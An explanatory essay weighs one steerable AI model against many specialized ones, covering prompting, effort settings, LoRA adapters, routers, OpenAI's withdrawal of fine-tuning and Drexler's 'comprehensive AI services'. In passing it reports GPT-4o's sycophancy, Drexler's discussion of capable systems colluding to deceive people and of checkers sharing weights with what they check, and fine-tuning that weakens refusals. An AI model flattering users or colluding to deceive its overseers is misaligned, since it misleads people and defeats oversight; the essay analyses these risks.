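# One steerable AI model or many specialized ones: how AI will be deployed, and what it means for oversight

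## Steering a model and retraining it

General-purpose AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude do many kinds of work for different organizations, few of which want to use them unmodified. An organization can steer a model, which changes how it behaves while it runs without changing its learned parameters, or train it further, which produces a separate version. Some observers expect a few steerable models to serve nearly everybody, others expect a great many specialized models, and others expect a lasting mixture. The outcome matters for oversight as well as for business. An auditor, who tests whether a model meets stated requirements, has a different job when thousands of customers share one model under thousands of settings than when each customer runs its own model.

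Three customers might use the same model for different work. A hospital wants an assistant that drafts discharge letters in the house format, keeps to the hospital's list of approved drugs and refers anything doubtful to a doctor. A bank wants to sort several million customer messages a month, with no investment advice in the replies. A game studio wants villains who stay in character while threatening the player.

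### Parameters, training and inference

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in large grids (matrices). Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) describes how a model processes a request. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a whole number. The model runs those numbers through its matrices in a long chain of multiplications to produce a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, so a 200-token answer takes 200 repetitions.

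Training sets a model's parameters. The developer feeds the model an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the right next token more probable. Post-training then uses smaller collections of examples and often reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's answers and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A base model here means the general model from which people make tuned versions, whether or not it has gone through post-training.

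A model's weights stay fixed during inference, which is the use of the model after training. If the hospital corrects the same mistake in forty letters on Monday, the model will make it again on Tuesday unless somebody has put the correction into its instructions or its training.

### Steering

The easiest way to steer a model is to give it instructions. An operator usually writes a system prompt, a text that the software places ahead of every conversation. The studio uses it to describe its pirate captain, and the bank uses it to forbid investment advice. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company trains its models to give system messages priority over developer messages, and developer messages priority over user messages. Without some ranking of this kind, any customer of the bank could override its rule by typing a new instruction.

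Supplied documents can give a model information it did not learn in training. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's largest current model, has a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so a drug that the hospital approved in September is not in its weights. The hospital can include its drug list in the request, since the model accepts about a million tokens at once. For larger collections, software searches the hospital's files and adds only the relevant pages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Anthropic describes all this as "steering, not teaching," since the documents influence only one request and do not change the model.

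The main numeric setting used to be temperature, which governs how much chance enters the choice of each token. The newest models have mostly dropped it. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, part of the documentation for Amazon's cloud service, gives 1.0 as the only temperature the model accepts, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting whenever the model reasons before answering. Effort has replaced temperature, and Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels from "low" to "max". At a low level the model thinks less, makes fewer calls to outside tools and costs less. Effort is still a narrow control. On Claude Fable 5.2 it barely changes the length of replies, and Anthropic advises developers to use the prompt for that. Researchers have built finer controls, including preference vectors, which are lists of weights summing to one that set how much each aim counts, and activation steering,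 which alters a model's internal signals as it computes.

Steering depends on earlier training. The effort level is an input sent with the request, and it has an effect only because Anthropic trained the model to respond to it. The same is true of system prompts. OpenAI observes that they are easy to modify but affect a model's output less than changes in post-training do. It learned this from dealing with sycophancy, the habit of flattering the user, in its earlier model GPT-4o. In 2025 it withdrew one GPT-4o update and rewrote the system prompt of the version that stayed in service. For GPT-5, it trained against the habit directly. The sycophancy score fell from 0.145 to 0.052, but so much else had changed between the two models that the drop is weak evidence about the effect of prompts.

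### Retraining

Fine-tuning, or tuning, continues training an existing model on examples of the desired behavior. The studio might collect a thousand lines by its own writers, each paired with the player's line it answers, and train the model until it is likely to reply in that style.

Full fine-tuning can change every parameter in a model. It needs a lot of memory because the training software stores several extra numbers for each parameter. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) cites a rule of thumb of 16 gigabytes per billion parameters, or 128 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model whose weights alone fill about 16. The result is a second model as large as the original. AWS's *FFT* recommends full fine-tuning for large shifts of domain and large, high-quality data sets, and warns that small data sets risk "catastrophic forgetting", in which the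 model loses abilities it had before.

An adapter avoids the second copy. It is a small set of added parameters that changes the base model's behavior while the base itself stays frozen. The commonest kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced on the hypothesis that the changes a model needs for a new task are simple enough to write down compactly. Take one weight matrix W of the base model and an input x, a row of numbers. The base computes xW. With an adapter, in the notation of Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *InfiniLoRA*, the result is

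output = xW + xAB

where A and B are two thin matrices and training touches only those two. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 parameters. At rank 16, A has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and B has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so the adapter adds 131,072 parameters, about 0.8% of the matrix it modifies. Multiplying x by A squeezes 4,096 numbers into 16, and multiplying by B spreads the 16 out again; whatever the adapter has learned for this matrix must pass through that narrow place. The general count, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives it, is the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs. Doubling the rank therefore doubles the adapter, and at rank 2,048 it would be as large as W.

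Li and colleagues say adapters often come to 1% to 2% of the size of the whole model, but they can be far smaller. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the matrices in GPT-3, at rank 4, and got a 35-megabyte adapter for a 350-gigabyte model. One copy of the model and a hundred such adapters take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

Whether the small file performs as well as the full copy depends on how much the model has to learn. In *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines compared the two methods on Llama 3 and Qwen3, two families of open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download and retrain), using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. It found equal results on small and medium data sets and in reinforcement learning, where even rank 1 sufficed. LoRA fell behind once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*,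 Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures, even when the resulting models score equally.

Retraining also requires access to the model's weights or to a developer's tuning service, and one large service, OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning, is closing. It stopped accepting new organizations in May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Their tuned versions will run until OpenAI retires the base models.

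### Three reasons to specialize

Organizations want a model of their own for different reasons, and steering may satisfy one of them and fail another.

The studio prefers menacing responses, while the hospital prefers cautious ones. The base model can produce both, so the difficulty is getting the right kind reliably, and a well-written prompt may be enough for that.

A model may lack knowledge or skill. The hospital's drug list is knowledge the model lacks, and documents supply it. Skill is harder to supply, because documents help little without practice. OpenAI's *Optimizing LLM Accuracy* compares supplying knowledge to letting a candidate bring the textbook to an exam, and supplying skill to having the candidate attend class for six months beforehand.

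Tuning can lower the cost of easy, high-volume work like the bank's sorting. A large model would do it well, but at a high price, and the bank would pay to send the same long instructions with every message. Tuning can build those instructions into the weights, or make a small model as good as a large one at that single task.

An experiment in the same OpenAI guide shows that these reasons are distinct. The task was to correct errors in Icelandic sentences, scored from 0 to 100 by overlap with a reference correction. GPT-4 scored 62 with only an instruction, 70 with three worked examples in the prompt, and 87 after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. The smaller GPT-3.5, with the same tuning, scored 78, higher than the untuned GPT-4 with its best prompt. When OpenAI then added retrieved examples to the tuned GPT-4, its score dropped by four points. The model had lacked practice at the task, and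 extra material to read did not help. These are old models, so the gaps are a poor guide to how much a 2026 model would gain.

Many teams misjudge which problem they have. In *When to fine tune and when not to*, a practitioner guesses that perhaps 75% of the teams he sees using fine-tuning could get good results from simpler techniques such as prompting. He also finds retrieval much simpler for most gaps in knowledge. Teams that want to cut costs don't always need to fine-tune either. In July 2026, Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, cost a fifth as much per token as Sol, the largest, according to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026). The bank could first try a small general model with a good prompt.

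### Four arrangements

An AI provider that serves the hospital, the bank and the studio can set up its machines in four ways.

| Arrangement | What the provider stores | How the three customers get different behavior |
|---|---|---|
| One steered model | One full set of parameters | Each sends its own instructions, documents and settings |
| One base with many adapters | One full set, plus a small file per customer | The server adds the customer's adapter to the shared base |
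| Many separate models | A full set per customer | Each uses its own fully tuned copy |
| Several models behind a router | A few full sets | Software picks a model for each request |

Adapters let customers share computation as well as storage. Using the method Chen and colleagues describe, a server can run requests from the hospital and the bank through the base model in one batch. It computes xW for all the requests together, then computes xAB separately for each and adds it to the result. The server can also load an adapter only when a request calls for it, but this takes memory and adds waiting time, and both increase with the number of adapters in use.

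A router is software that sends each request to one of several models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT's router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as users switching models manually, and planned to merge the models into one eventually. In December 2025, it removed the automatic switch to the reasoning model for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported. Both models were generalists, but a router can also choose among specialists. Every specialist still takes a prompt, so real systems often combine specialization with steering.

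### What counts as one model

Product names are a poor guide to the number of models. OpenAI called GPT-5 a "unified system", but it contained several models. The same launch included "gpt-5-thinking-pro", which was gpt-5-thinking set to use more computation on each answer, although its name suggests a separate model. Counting sets of parameters is a better rule. Two requests go to the same model if the same parameters are used to compute both answers.

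By that rule, the size tiers of a product family are different models. Anthropic says that choosing between Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus swaps one set of frozen weights for another. OpenAI updates its tiers separately, so the current family in its guide includes GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna alongside GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. But none of these is a specialized model, meaning one whose parameters somebody tuned for a single task, domain, customer or set of preferences. If the hospital rents the large tier and the bank rents the small one, they are using two general models, which is not evidence that specialized models will prevail.

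A model that a company sells under several system prompts is still one model. The same weights produce both the pirate captain and the discharge clerk, so a flaw in those weights can appear in either.

An adapter that a server loads on request is hard to classify, because at least 98% of the parameters may belong to the shared base. With LoRA, an engineer can add the adapter's product AB to the base weights W once and store the sum, which gives the hospital its own full-sized model. The answers are the same, apart from rounding, if the server keeps the adapter in a separate file and adds its contribution during each request. Each combination of base and adapter therefore counts as a model however the provider stores it, even though all the combinations share one base.

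Regulators in the European Union count models differently, by who did the training and how much computation it used. Under the European Commission's guidelines, as summarized in the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), later fine-tuning by the original developer never creates a new model. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Training an adapter on a few thousand discharge letters uses far less than that, so the hospital's version would not count as a new model, however differently it behaves.

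## The case for one steerable model

People who expect convergence on one model usually mean a few general models in different sizes, which customers steer instead of retraining. They argue that general models improve faster than customers can retrain, and that better instruction-following removes most reasons to tune. They also argue that work that looks narrow usually needs broad understanding, and that a provider can run and upgrade one shared model more cheaply than many separate ones.

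### The pace of new models

OpenAI released a new general model about every two months between GPT-5, on August 7, 2025, and GPT-6.2, on November 17, 2026. Seven other numbered releases came in between, according to endoflife.date, a tracker that anyone can help edit. (The count leaves out GPT-5.3, which came only in chat and coding versions.) If the hospital needs four months to collect good discharge letters, tune a model on them and have doctors check the results, two newer general models will probably have come out by then, and the hospital's version will still have the abilities of the older model it tuned.

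The frequency of model releases is a poor guide to how much better models get at discharge letters. In OpenAI's Icelandic experiment, a tuned GPT-3.5 outperformed an untuned GPT-4, so tuning improved results on that task more than moving up a generation did. Customers could also tune the newer model if the provider allowed it, but OpenAI lists fine-tuning as "Not supported" on GPT-6 Astra. Its customers must therefore choose between an old model they can tune and a new one they can't, and some of the general model's lead comes from that policy.

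### Instructions in place of training

*The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) attributes the second premise to "model maximalists", who hold that the largest models keep getting better at more things, so customers have less need to adjust the weights. OpenAI's documentation gives them some support, describing GPT-6 Astra as better than the company's earlier models at following instructions, especially long ones. Developers can also send a GPT-6 model a correction while it is still working. Most of what the hospital wants (the house format, the approved drugs, the rule about doubtful cases) is easy to write down, and a model that reliably follows written rules doesn't need a thousand examples of them.

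Closer attention to instructions has a drawback. OpenAI warns that Astra is more sensitive to the contents of the files it reads, and that unclear or conflicting guidance may make it pause and stop work early. If a hospital gives the model one document with an instruction to complete every letter and another with an instruction to stop when in doubt, someone has to write down which takes priority.

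The studio's pirate captain is harder to put into rules. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer who creates characters with a tuned GPT-4.1 reports that prompts and retrieval weren't enough to keep a personality consistent. That is one person's experience with a model from April 2025, and GPT-6 might do better. Still, it suggests that this premise is weakest for behavior that people can recognize but struggle to describe.

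*The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* also gives a reason to doubt that the big models are becoming more general. It argues that the large labs focus on a few uses and train their models to work in the labs' own harnesses (the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and feedback), which makes the models less adaptable elsewhere. It cites Mario Zechner, who struggled to get particular behaviors out of GPT in Pi, an open-source harness. Customers who build their own software around a rented model could have the same trouble.

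### Narrow tasks and broad understanding

Daniel Miessler argues from the nature of work in *Why I Believe in SOTA Models Over Custom Ones* ("SOTA" is short for state of the art), an essay he published on his own site on March 10, 2026. He observes that people are better at labeling emails, writing reports, processing security events and searching a network for threats when they are smarter and have more general experience of life, even though each looks like a job for a small specialist. The bank's sorting is a fair test of the idea. If a customer writes "my husband died in March and his card still works", the message mentions a card, but a sensible clerk would send it to the bereavement team.

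Miessler forecasts that companies will use something like Anthropic's range of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku rather than many tiny specialized models. He expects the best general models, including open-source ones, to keep falling in price, and organizations to supply the context for each task. Under the rule of counting parameters, such a range counts as several general models.

He also writes that he has never believed in fine-tuning and has preferred the best general model since 2023. But *Custom Models Are AI's Killer App* (Miessler, 2023) urged businesses to turn their messages, logs and documents into a custom model stacked on top of a large one such as GPT-3. In both essays, his aim is an AI that knows the whole business. In 2023, so few documents fitted in a prompt that they had to go into training. Prompts can now hold far more, so his change of method is a small piece of evidence for the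 second premise.

Miessler's essay offers an analogy with human experts but no measurements. The analogy works better against small, narrow models than against tuning, because a tuned version of a broad model starts with the same breadth, although the added training may reduce it. The argument rules out tuning only if good instructions can achieve what tuning would.

### Shared costs and shared upgrades

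Testing a model for $1 million costs a provider $10 per customer if 100,000 customers share the model, but the full $1 million if the provider tests a version for one customer. The costs of training a model and making it run faster are spread in the same way. In September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at no more than half the price of their predecessors (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). The company credited improvements in inference and caching. To benefit, customers had to change little more than the model's name in their software.

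Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Suppose the bank sorts three million messages a month with reasoning switched off, and each request takes 1,000 tokens of instructions and text and returns a ten-token label. The bank would pay $300 a month for 3 billion input tokens and $15 for 30 million output tokens. If tuning let it drop 900 of the 1,000 input tokens per request, it would save $270 a month at the same price per token, which would barely cover a day of an engineer's pay.

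Upgrades are easier with a single untuned model. The bank can move its prompt to the next model with some editing and testing, but an adapter fits only the weights it was trained on, so the bank would have to train a new one. Cheaper serving isn't by itself a reason to prefer an untuned model, because customers with adapters also share a base model and gain from the same engineering.

### One model for people who disagree

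Researchers in pluralistic alignment, the effort to make AI serve people whose values differ, have another reason to want a steerable model. If a developer trains a model on the average of everyone's ratings, minority preferences can vanish. Training a separate model for each group avoids that, but the number of models grows quickly with the number of aims. If users can divide 100% among three aims, such as candor, caution and brevity, in steps of 10%, there are 66 possible combinations. With five aims there are 1,001. A single model that takes the weights as an input could cover all of these combinations and the values in between, if it follows the weights accurately.

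### OpenAI's plan to unify its models

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known commitment to convergence in a post on February 12, 2025. *OpenAI Roadmap and characters*, another forum thread, reproduces it. Altman wrote that OpenAI hated the model picker, the menu from which ChatGPT users choose a model, and wanted to return to "magic unified intelligence". He said GPT-4.5 would be OpenAI's last model without built-in reasoning. GPT-5 would combine the GPT series with the o-series of reasoning models, and OpenAI would no longer ship o3 as a separate product. Several users in the thread immediately objected. They had learned from experience which model they preferred for tasks such as business suggestions or code, and they did not want hidden software choosing for them.

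OpenAI departed from the plan within ten weeks. It released GPT-4.1, which OpenAI's *Models* calls its "smartest non-reasoning model", on April 14, 2025, and o3 two days later, according to endoflife.date. That August it released GPT-5 as several models behind a router. Robert Nishihara, co-founder of the AI platform company Anyscale, told Fortune (2025) that "it's hard to build one model that is the best at everything".

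Users disliked the change as well. According to The Decoder, some found the routing opaque and suspected OpenAI of sending expensive requests to cheap models. OpenAI gave them back a choice of modes and restored GPT-4o, which it had removed from ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers preferred the older model and needed time to move their work. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026. The Decoder reported that Altman responded to the protests by accepting that no single model works well for everyone and promising users more control over how OpenAI's models behave.

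Since then OpenAI has merged some kinds of model and kept others apart. GPT-5 used one model for quick answers and another for reasoning, while GPT-6 Luna does both, depending on the effort setting. OpenAI also names GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, as the replacement for its deep research models and most of its Codex models, which it had tuned for programming. It has released no new Codex model since February 2026.

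But OpenAI still sells separate models for speech and images, and on November 5, 2026 it added GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and checking security flaws. It also still sells models of different sizes. In July Axios described a "jumble" of model names, reasoning levels and subscription tiers, and by October OpenAI's *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026) presented a "suite of models" for different kinds of work. Unification has gone furthest in reasoning and programming, where one set of weights can do what two or three did before. This partial unification fits Miessler's forecast better than Altman's.

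### The end of self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI opened its self-serve tuning service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organizations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. It is closing the service in three steps. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting organizations that had never tuned a model. On July 2, it shut out those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. On January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will no longer be able to start new training jobs.

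OpenAI promised in its notice to run existing tuned models until the base model is "deprecated". This caused some confusion, because OpenAI otherwise uses that word for a model that still works but has a retirement date. Its retirement list makes clear that tuned versions shut down on the same day as the base model.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. The minimum is three months for image models and specialized variants, such as the Codex and deep research models, and previews may get as little as two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions would shut down on January 14, 2027. These are generally available models, but they got three months' notice instead of six, with no reason listed. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1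 on the last permitted day will have eight days to use the result, unless OpenAI's sales team agrees to provide dedicated capacity.

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the closure to developers. The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and that it therefore saw fewer uses that required tuning. This is almost word for word the second premise, and OpenAI is the company best placed to know how customers use its models.

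Customers replied in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, but none posted test results. One asked whether the money spent on a tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted, and pointed out that OpenAI offered only GPT-4.1 variants for tuning on examples and only o4-mini for reinforcement learning. Another complained that new models had brought steep price rises in 2026, though the September cuts have since weakened that complaint. A customer who had tuned a model for professional work objected that general models were never accurate enough in every profession.

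### What the withdrawal is evidence of

Demand for the service may well have been weak, but OpenAI contributed to that. By May 2026, its customers could tune only models that were at least about a year old. A company that preferred an untuned GPT-5.5 to a tuned GPT-4.1 was choosing the newer model, so its choice is weak evidence of whether it would have paid to tune GPT-5.5.

Tuning is also expensive to support. Rinat Abdullin, who founded the AI consultancy BitGN, argues in Sawers' article that tuning works but takes too much money and time, and carries too much risk, for both vendors and users. OpenAI's incident reports show some of the work involved. In September 2025, OpenAI warned that high load was delaying tuning jobs (OpenAI, 2025), and another time it had to repair an outage that affected only tuned versions of GPT-4o mini. Two incidents can't establish what the service cost, and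 the first suggests that many customers were still using it. One forum user guessed that OpenAI simply wanted the computing power back.

Safety could have played a part, since a customer's training can weaken the refusals a developer built into a model, and the developer's own tests don't cover the altered version. OpenAI has applied extra biological and chemical safeguards to its reasoning models since GPT-5, so there are now more protections that such training could weaken. Sawers quotes nothing about safety, though, so this is a guess.

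OpenAI's withdrawal of tuning looks more like simplification than an attempt to keep customers. It does push customers toward OpenAI's newest models and stop them from training a cheap model to replace an expensive one. But a model tuned at OpenAI gives its owner a reason to stay, and ending the service removes that reason. OpenAI is also dropping tools for steering. It set November 30, 2026 as the end date for its reusable prompts and its Agent Builder, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) record that affected business customers can no longer create custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions. Since OpenAI is dropping both tuning and steering tools in the same year, it may be simplifying its product range more than judging between the two methods.

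Sawers noted in May 2026 that businesses could still tune other companies' models, with Gemini available through Google's cloud and Claude through Amazon's. Earlier in the year, Microsoft had extended tuning of GPT-4o on its cloud until at least the end of September, with hosting until March 31, 2027. Microsoft said that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, or billions each on average. Such heavy use by so few customers is consistent with OpenAI's account that most customers no longer need tuning, but also with a minority depending on it. OpenAI could test this better by offering tuning for GPT-6 and seeing which customers paid for it.

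## The case for many specialized models

People who expect many specialized models argue that most of the work companies give to AI is narrow and repetitive, and that a small tuned model can do it for less than a large general one. They add that a company's private data and judgment won't all fit in a prompt, and that companies want to own whatever sets them apart rather than depend on one supplier for it. A customer can accept some of these premises and reject others. The bank cares mostly about cost, while the studio might pay extra for a villain that no competitor can copy.

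### Small models for repeated work

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak and colleagues, 2025) applies the first two premises to agents, which are programs that finish a task by calling a language model repeatedly and letting it use other software. The bank's agent might make one call to label a message, another to find the account number and another to fill in a form. Developers write long prompts to hold a large model to each of these small jobs. Belcak and colleagues think a small model tuned for the job would do just as well. They count a model as small if it runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough for one user, which in 2025 included most models under 10 billion parameters.

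"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates that serving a model with 7 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. The paper also expects a tuned model to be more consistent. Ordinary code reads the output of most of an agent's calls to a model, so a reply in the wrong format can break the program, and a model trained on a single format should make that mistake less often.

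The paper gives a procedure for moving an agent from a large model to small ones. The developer records every call and reply, removes personal data, and groups similar calls to find the recurring tasks. The developer then picks a small model for each task, tunes it on the recorded examples, and repeats the process as new records come in. The paper suggests 10,000 to 100,000 examples. The bank handles three million messages a month, so it would collect that many within about a day. But the examples are the large model's answers, so the small model will also learn the large model's mistakes unless somebody corrects them. The procedure also needs a capable general model to begin with.

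The 10-to-30-fold saving comes from the model's size, not from tuning. If a small general model sorts the bank's messages well enough with a prompt, the bank gets most of the saving without training a model.

The authors address the main objections. One is that a provider serving everybody keeps its machines busy, while a specialist's machines often sit idle, and that a company running its own models must also pay people to maintain them. The authors accept this as a valid view and say "the jury is still out", but they hope better scheduling software and cheaper infrastructure will settle the question in their favor. Adapters that share one base model would also help, because requests for different specialists could keep the same machine busy.

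They would still have an agent call a large model, sparingly, when it needs open conversation or general reasoning. A survey, *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (October 2025), takes much the same position, with small models as the default and large ones as a fallback for hard reasoning, safety-critical judgment and very long documents.

### Drexler's AI services

The idea of dividing AI into many limited parts is older than today's language models. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative to a single artificial general intelligence (AGI). Most writers on the dangers of advanced AI at the time pictured an AGI as an agent that would improve itself and pursue goals across the world.

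Drexler's argument begins with AI research, which consists of tasks such as designing, training and testing systems. AI can automate these tasks like any others. As it does, developers can produce new services faster and for more purposes, until the services together can do anything people want, although no single service can. Because one of these services is developing new services, Drexler saw little practical reason to build an all-purpose agent that rewrites itself.

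Drexler also thought the collection would be safer. A developer can test a translation service by itself before release, limit the information it receives and restart it from a fixed state. Other systems can check its work. A common worry was that very capable systems would collude to deceive people. Drexler answered that collusion is fragile among many systems that have different knowledge and roles and cannot see most of one another's actions. But he thought services could still help people build risky agents, strengthen criminals or make products more addictive, and that a group of connected services might begin to act like an agent nobody had designed.

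Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied in a blog post, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He found it plausible that AI services would replace people in most mentally difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he thought powerful services would be hard to make safe one by one, while weak services would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent. He also argued that many tasks do not divide cleanly. To write the post, for example, he had to keep a changing impression of Drexler's whole theory in mind. People also use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, it is more efficient to build them once, in a system that picks up new tasks without retraining.

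On that last point, Ngo described general language models fairly well. A single set of weights can now write letters, sort messages and role-play as a pirate, and it can take on a new task when given a paragraph of instructions.

Drexler's forecast is compatible with either one steerable model or many specialized ones, because he defined a service by what it does and left open how it is built. A single steerable model can provide a thousand services. His safety argument depends more on having many models. If the hospital's letter-writer and the system that checks its letters run on the same weights, they may well miss the same errors, even if their prompts are very different.

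### When a narrow task needs broad knowledge

A narrow task can require broad ability, and the case for specialization is weakest when it assumes otherwise. Drexler rejected that assumption, using translation as his example. Translation is tightly bounded because text goes in and text comes out, but a good translator has to know about sports, chemistry, history and people's motives. He expected developers to keep adding such knowledge as translation improved.

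He also described an experiment in which Google trained one translation model on 12 language pairs. It had 278 million parameters, the same as a model for a single pair, and came "reasonably close" to the best single-pair models. Larger multilingual models then improved on the earlier single-pair results, even though each pair looks like a natural job for a specialist.

Belcak and colleagues answer what they call "the most popularly cited belief" against small models, that large ones have an advantage in general understanding. They argue that studies of how ability grows with size usually hold the model's design constant, whereas small models do better with designs of their own. Those studies also leave out tuning, which can raise a small model to the required standard on one task. A small model can reason for longer on the same compute, because each step uses less. Finally, they argue that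 agents break complex problems into pieces so simple that broad understanding adds little.

This reply is convincing when software writes the input. Turning a completed form into a database entry, for example, involves a narrow range of inputs and outputs. In the bank's sorting task, the model picks one of perhaps twenty labels, but customers can write anything. The woman whose dead husband's card still works is writing about a bereavement. Recognizing that is the only hard part, so dividing the task into smaller steps won't help. Tuning will help if the training examples include enough messages like hers, but it is least reliable for the odd messages that appear once a year, where a mistake may matter most.

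Supporters of specialization can recommend tuning a large model, which would keep most of its breadth, but companies would then lose much of the saving from using a small one. The claim that specialists offer both advantages therefore needs evidence that the same model is both better and far cheaper on the same task. Measured results vary a good deal from task to task.

### Private judgment and ownership

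Prompts and retrieval can supply much private data, such as a hospital's drug list. Judgment is harder to supply because the people who have it often can't write it down. A senior doctor may correct thousands of draft letters without being able to state the rule behind the corrections. At 1,500 tokens each, 10,000 letters would come to 15 million tokens, about fifteen times GPT-6 Astra's input limit. Tuning can use all of them, while retrieval can find the ten most like the current letter, so the limit matters only where a few well-chosen examples aren't enough.

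Companies also hope that a model trained on their own records will be hard to copy. The technology research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) called such data "a key differentiator" and expected companies to sell access to their models, even to competitors. Selling to competitors would earn a company money but also share its advantage with them.

Dependence on a supplier is a more immediate concern. Gartner analyst Gene Alvarez warned in October 2026 that AI systems were "binding processes to single-source vendor monopolies" (quoted in Gibson, 2026, *These are Gartner’s top strategic technology trends for 2027*). OpenAI's customers experienced this dependence when the company withdrew from tuning. A company that tunes an open-weight model can keep the model file and run it as long as it has suitable machines.

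Tuning also ties the user to one model, because an adapter, unlike a prompt, can't be moved to another. Concern about depending on a supplier is therefore a good reason to use open-weight models, but not necessarily to tune them.

### Tinker

Thinking Machines Lab, the company that compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, has built its business on these premises. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, leads the company. Its first product was Tinker, a fine-tuning service launched on October 1, 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines launches Tinker language model fine-tuning service* (2025). *One Year of Tinker* (2026) is the company's own account of the service's first year.

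With Tinker, the customer writes the training program and keeps control of the data, while Thinking Machines runs the graphics processors. Four commands connect the two:

- "sample" has the model generate text.
- "forward_backward" measures the model's error on a batch of examples and calculates how the parameters should change to reduce it.
- "optim_step" makes those changes.
- "save_state" stores the training so far.

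To teach by example, the hospital's program would send a batch of good letters, update the parameters and repeat. For reinforcement learning, it would have the model write several draft letters, score them by the hospital's own standards and use the scores to update the parameters. The company says it never trains on customers' content.

Thinking Machines Lab maintains that the market for customized models was small because the tools were poor, not because tuning lacked value. It says that before Tinker, a customer had to hire an infrastructure team, find processors, set up software and investigate failed runs. This is only partly right, because OpenAI had already offered managed tuning for years, which let customers avoid most of that work, although with fewer methods and only on OpenAI's models. OpenAI attributes the weak demand to better general models, and each company's explanation suits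 its own business.

Tinker began with 14 text-only models from the Qwen and Llama families. In its first year the company added more than 20, from Qwen, Nemotron, Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and its own Inkling family. The models now range from 4 billion to a trillion parameters. Most accept images, and Inkling added audio support in July 2026. The longer list gives customers more choice, but it is weak evidence of demand because it owes a lot to the number of open-weight models that other developers released.

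The company says business customers have trained models that beat the leading general models at their tasks. It lists publicly disclosed results in financial judgment, hardware design, search agents, specialized coding, audio analysis and prediction. The list omits which general models lost, by how much, and how well they were prompted. One chart does include numbers, for a training method developed at MIT that raised a small Qwen model's accuracy in using tools from 42.9% untuned to 70.6%, compared with 63.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. That gain is large, but the Qwen model is from an older generation, and the chart includes no leading general model.

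Thinking Machines released Inkling, the first model of its own, in July 2026. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company acknowledged that Inkling was not the strongest model available and was betting that businesses would rather customize a model than rent the smartest one. It announced a successor, Inkling 2 Small, on November 6, which the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi covered in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！* (2026). Despite its name, the model has 594 billion parameters, of which it uses 17 billion for each token, and is far too big for the consumer devices that Belcak and colleagues had in mind.

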